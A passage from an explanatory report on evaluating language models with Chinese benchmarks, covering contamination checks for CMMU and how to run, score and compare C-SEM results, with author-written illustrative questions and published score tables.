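Other tests show how much models have improved since then. GPT-4V scored about 56% on MMMU, and *MME-SCI* (2025) reports MMMU scores of 72.2% for InternVL3-78B and 68.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, both open models. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, reports 91% for GPT-5 with thinking, 84% for GPT-4o and 79% for the models in fourteenth place. A current frontier model would almost certainly score far above 30% on CMMU.

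We can't work out how large the gap is from these results, because the questions and the scoring differ. English scores are an especially weak guide. On the FlagEvalMM leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 4.2 on average on English tests but 13.5 on Chinese ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B ranked better in Chinese (2.5) than in English (5.4).

### Contamination

The validation files, public since January 2024, include written explanations for most questions, so a model that trained on them could have learned the solution as well as the answer. CircularEval helps only a little, because moving the options catches a model that memorised the letter of the right answer but not one that memorised its content.

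Comparing the validation and test scores can reveal this kind of contamination. The ten models from early 2024 provide a baseline because their developers almost certainly trained them before BAAI released the questions. On average, they scored 0.2 points higher on the test set, and no model's two scores differed by more than a point, so the two halves are about equally hard. For a newer model, chance alone could produce a gap of about three points, or somewhat more because models tend to get sub-questions of the same question right or wrong together. A validation score ten points above the test score would be strong evidence of contamination.

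A small gap doesn't rule out contamination. Suppose a model would get 60% on fresh questions but has memorised a tenth of the validation answers. Memorisation helps only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so its score rises by four points, which is hard to tell from chance. The comparison also can't detect training on exam questions from other websites, because this could raise both scores equally. And it requires a test-set score, which BAAI may no longer provide.

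An evaluator who has only the validation set can change the questions instead. *MDK12-Bench* (2025), a newer test with 141,000 school questions in six subjects, does this during the test by varying the images, the wording and the question type. With CMMU, an evaluator could change the numbers in a physics problem, or remove the options from a multiple-choice question and ask for the answer itself. A large drop in score after the numbers change would suggest memorisation, as long as the new problem is no harder. Removing the options is a weaker check, because it makes most questions harder even for a model that has never seen them.

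Another check is to leave out the images. According to the CMMU paper, every question needs its picture, so a model that answers many of them correctly without the pictures has either memorised them or found enough information in the text. To tell these apart, the evaluator can give the same questions, without images, to a model trained before January 2024. If the older model fails questions that the newer one answers correctly, memorisation is a possible explanation, but the newer model may simply know more or guess better.

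## How to run C-SEM and read its scores

### The four tasks

BAAI's *FlagEval*, the toolkit's overview page, lists the four tasks in C-SEM version 1.0 but has no sample questions, so the questions below are illustrations, not items from the test. Each has four options because BAAI's leaderboard uses 25% as C-SEM's chance level.

| Task | Illustrative question | Options | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
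| Lexical Level Semantic Relationship Classification (LLSRC) | “花瓣”和“花”是什么关系? (How are "petal" and "flower" related?) | A 同义 (same meaning), B 反义 (opposites), C 部分与整体 (part and whole), D 种属 (kind and category) | C |
| Sentence Level Semantic Relationship Classification (SLSRC) | “雨下得很大,比赛取消了。”前后两部分是什么关系? ("It rained hard, the match was cancelled." How do the two parts relate?) | A 转折 (contrast), B 因果 (cause and effect), C 选择 (alternatives), D 递进 (escalation) | B |
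| Sentence Level Polysemous Words Classification (SLPWC) | “妈妈在打毛衣。”哪一项中的“打”意思相同? ("Mum is knitting a sweater." Where does 打 have the same meaning?) | A 打电话 (make a phone call), B 打草鞋 (weave straw sandals), C 打酱油 (buy soy sauce), D 打鼓 (beat a drum) | B |
| Sentence Level Rhetoric Figure Classification (SLRFC) | “春风抚摸着孩子们的脸。”用了什么修辞手法? ("The spring breeze strokes the children's faces." Which figure of speech is this?) | A 夸张 (exaggeration), B 排比 (parallelism), C 拟人 (personification), D 反问 (rhetorical question) | C |

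In the first question, the word for "petal" contains the character for "flower". A model that relies on shared characters might take a petal for a kind of flower and choose D. The second sentence leaves out the word for "so", as Chinese often does, and the model has to infer the causal link. This task's name could also describe questions about how two words within a sentence relate, and it is unclear from BAAI's overview which kind of question the task uses.

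The third question tests the verb 打, whose basic meaning is "to hit". A model that has learned only this meaning would choose the drum. The fourth is easy with these options, but it would be a bad question if "metaphor" were one of them, because some people count personification as a kind of metaphor. Writers of such questions have to choose the labels carefully and check that other people reach the same answer.

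### What is missing from the documentation

C-SEM seems to have no paper in English or Chinese. BAAI's overview doesn't give the number of questions, their authors or a release date. It refers users to a README file in the toolkit's "csem" folder, which is the first place to look for these details.

Old links to that file probably no longer work. An earlier listing on Ecosyste.ms places the file in the GitHub repository FlagOpen/FlagEval, but in April 2025 BAAI created a new repository at that address. The new repository is less than 7 KB, so it can hardly contain a test set. Its description, also listed on Ecosyste.ms, points to flageval-baai/FlagEval for the toolkit. The toolkit's installation instructions still use the old address, so anyone who follows them will probably download the wrong repository.

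C-SEM has no paper, so the source of its questions is also unknown. If BAAI's team took them from dictionaries or school exercises, models may have seen many of them in training. If the team wrote new ones, models would have been unlikely to train on them before version 1.0 was public, but more likely to afterward.

BAAI doesn't report how often annotators agreed on an answer, although the answers to semantic questions can be debatable. If informed readers would disagree with the answer key on one question in twenty, a model that always gave the readers' answer would score 95%. A difference in score between two top models could then reflect how well they match the annotators' habits rather than how well they understand Chinese.

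Small differences between C-SEM scores are harder to interpret when the test has fewer questions. If C-SEM had 1,000 questions, a score of 79.5% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With 200 questions, the margin would be about 5.6 points. An evaluator who has the files can count the questions and calculate the margin for each task.

### Running version 1.0

BAAI's overview doesn't specify a prompt, a number of solved examples or a scoring rule for version 1.0. Evaluators who can't find these in the README have to choose them and should publish their choices with the score. A 5-shot test scored by accuracy is the sensible default, because BAAI's leaderboard uses this setup for version 2. If the files have no separate example questions, evaluators can take five from each task and leave them out of the scoring.

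It is best to report a score for each of the four tasks as well as an overall score. A model could be good at identifying figures of speech, which Chinese schools teach explicitly, and poor at telling word senses apart. The overall score also depends on the weighting. If one task has 900 questions and another has 100, a model that gets 90% on the first and 50% on the second scores 86% overall when all questions are weighted equally, but 70% when the two tasks are.

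BAAI's documentation for C-SEM doesn't mention CircularEval, the option-rotation rule that CMMU uses. Without rotation, a model that favours one letter could score higher if that letter is correct more often than the others. Evaluators can check how often each letter is the answer and report a second score with the options rotated.

The licence is unlikely to be an obstacle. Most of the toolkit is under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, and the exceptions BAAI lists are for image datasets and code for testing image models.

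### Version 2 on the leaderboard

The Open Chinese LLM Leaderboard uses C-SEM version 2. In October 2024, BAAI's *FlagEval* overview still listed version 1.0 as the current open-source version, so version 2 seems to have gone into use on the leaderboard without a public release in the toolkit. BAAI had announced only that future versions would cover more kinds of semantic knowledge, and it doesn't explain what changed in version 2.

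C-SEM is one of seven tests on the leaderboard. The others are CMMLU, the text-only exam test, and Chinese versions of five English tests. The About page on Hugging Face gives these settings:

| Test | Solved examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| C-ARC (school science) | 25 | length-adjusted accuracy |
| C-HellaSwag (common sense) | 10 | length-adjusted accuracy |
| C-TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0 | probability given to true answers |
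| C-Winogrande (common sense) | 5 | accuracy |
| C-GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 | accuracy |
| C-SEM | 5 | accuracy |
| CMMLU (knowledge) | 5 | accuracy |

The leaderboard runs on the Language Model Evaluation Harness, open-source testing software from the research group EleutherAI. For multiple-choice tests, the harness usually calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. If C-SEM works this way, a model can't lose points by ignoring the requested format, as it can on CMMU, and even a very weak model should score around 25%.

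The 25% comes from the leaderboard's code on Hugging Face, which sets C-SEM's baseline to 25 and its human score to 100. That baseline is consistent with random guessing on four-option questions. On such questions, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 70%. A rise from 25% to 40% therefore represents as many additional known answers as a rise from 70% to 85%.

Nothing in the code shows that anyone measured the human score of 100. The code also sets the human score to 100 for C-GSM8K, but to 94 for C-TruthfulQA and C-Winogrande. Perfect human agreement on questions about word senses and figures of speech would be surprising. Until BAAI publishes human test results, it is safer not to describe a model as a certain number of points "below human level" on C-SEM.

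The same early version of the code also shows a missing result as 0. A C-SEM score of 0 therefore probably means the test did not run, since guessing alone should give about 25%. The code also averages all the accuracy figures it finds for a benchmark, so if the results file lists C-SEM's tasks separately, each task counts equally, however many questions it has.

### Reproducing a leaderboard score

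The About page gives a command for repeating the tests, but it doesn't work for C-SEM as printed. The page lists the task name for "C-SEM-V2" as "cmmlu", the same name it gives for CMMLU on the line below. This is apparently a copying mistake, because the leaderboard's code calls the task "c-sem-v2". Someone who follows the instructions would run CMMLU twice and report one of the scores as C-SEM.

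Changing the name may not be enough, because the page links to a version of EleutherAI's own software and gives no source for the C-SEM version 2 files. Other task names, such as "arc-challenge" and "hellaswag", belong to the English originals, so the printed command would probably run those tests in English.

The practical way to get a version 2 score is to submit the model to the leaderboard. The model must be public, have an open licence and load with a stable release of Hugging Face's Transformers library without custom code. The submitter should also convert the weights to the safetensors format and select the right numerical precision, because the wrong precision can cause errors. The leaderboard has no C-SEM scores for closed models such as GPT-4. BAAI doesn't rank them, partly because their developers can change them at any time.

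FlagEval publishes the leaderboard's scores on Hugging Face in a dataset called "results", and the submissions in another called "requests". These are the best places to look for newer C-SEM scores. The About page also describes a "details" dataset with a model's result on each question, but its example link leads to the English-language leaderboard from which BAAI copied the text, and FlagEval's own list of seven datasets has no equivalent. Outsiders therefore probably can't see which questions a model got wrong.

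### Scores from 2023

The most useful published comparison comes from BAAI itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aquila2 Technical Report*, tested BAAI's Aquila2 language models and eight others on a test called "SEM-Chinese". This is probably C-SEM, given the name, the 5-shot setting and the fact that BAAI ran it. But the authors cite no source for the test and don't give a version number. These are the percentages for the base models, before any training for chat, with CMMLU for comparison:

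| Model | SEM-Chinese | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 79.50 | 73.10 |
| Qwen-14B | 77.50 | 70.50 |
| Aquila2-70B | 74.29 | 47.42 |
| InternLM-20B | 72.90 | 59.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.20 | – |
| Baichuan2-13B | 64.90 | 62.00 |
| Qwen-7B | 61.08 | 64.20 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 55.83 | 57.07 |
| InternLM-7B | 51.48 | 51.80 |
| Aquila2-7B | 47.63 | 58.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.45 | 31.38 |

C-SEM separated 2023's models well. Their scores spanned 47 points, and the larger model scored higher in every family except Aquila2, where the 34B model beat the 70B one. The 70B model was experimental, and BAAI trained it on about 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with almost 1.9 trillion for the 34B model.

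If the questions have four options, Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing. A model that knew a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. The much larger Llama-2-70B beat several Chinese models, although Meta trained it mostly on English text. Scores therefore seem to depend heavily on general language ability as well as exposure to Chinese.

Some models ranked very differently on SEM-Chinese and CMMLU. Aquila2-70B came third on SEM-Chinese but second to last on CMMLU, while Aquila2-7B did better on CMMLU. This may be because SEM-Chinese measures understanding of language and CMMLU measures school and professional knowledge. The software could also be part of the reason, because the team ran SEM-Chinese in HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford University, and CMMLU with the method its makers recommend.

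The top result needs some caution because BAAI made both the test and the winning model. The lead over Qwen-14B is only two points, which could be chance if the test has a few hundred questions. The last stage of training for the larger Aquila2 models also included question-and-answer pairs, some with answer options and solved examples. These pairs could help on a 5-shot multiple-choice test even if none of the test's questions were in the training data.

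Zhang and colleagues also disclose in the Aquila2 report that test data from GSM8K, the English mathematics test, accidentally got into the training data. They recommend leaving Aquila2's GSM8K results out of comparisons. They report no leak for SEM-Chinese, and the GSM8K leak is not evidence of one.

### Newer "CSEM" scores may be from another test

*XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cybersecurity model from Alibaba, lists 5-shot results on a test called "CSEM", including 93.14% for Qwen3-14B and 43.81% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Nothing in the report links this test to BAAI, so these results can't be assumed to be C-SEM scores.

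For CSEM, the report cites a 2022 paper by Cui, Xue and Li on a "sentence-level" semantic benchmark. BAAI launched FlagEval a year later, and C-SEM also tests individual words. However, the reference may be wrong, because no paper with the cited title seems to exist. The report's reference for CMMLU also has a different preprint number from the one on BAAI's leaderboard. CSEM could still be C-SEM, but Alibaba's team would have to confirm this.

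Published scores also need checking. *XekRung Technical Report* gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same score, 43.81%, on CSEM and on OCNLI, a test of whether one Chinese sentence follows from another. It also gives the model 31.30% on both C-Eval and another knowledge test. One match could be a coincidence, but two suggest that someone may have copied results into the wrong rows.

These results therefore can't show whether C-SEM still separates strong models. The top score among the 2023 models was almost 80%, which left limited room for higher scores, and much stronger models may now score close together near the top. To find out, an evaluator could run several current models on the same version of the test and check whether the gaps between their scores exceed the margin of error.

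### Which scores can be compared

C-SEM scores are comparable only if they come from the same version, software and number of examples. The known setups differ:

| | Toolkit | Leaderboard | Aquila2 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | C-SEM v1.0 | C-SEM-V2 | SEM-Chinese |
| Version | 1.0 | 2 | not stated |
| Software | evaluator's choice | EleutherAI's harness | HELM |
| Solved examples | not specified in the overview | 5 | 5 |

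A model's score can depend on the software used to run the test, even when the questions are identical. For example, one program may compare the probabilities of the answer options, while another has the model write the letter of its answer. Even on the leaderboard, results can vary slightly with the batch size, the number of questions processed at once.

A model that scored 82% on the leaderboard would therefore not necessarily be better than Aquila2-34B, which scored 79.5%. To compare a new model with an old one, an evaluator should run both with the same files and settings. This is possible for the Aquila2 models because BAAI has released their weights.
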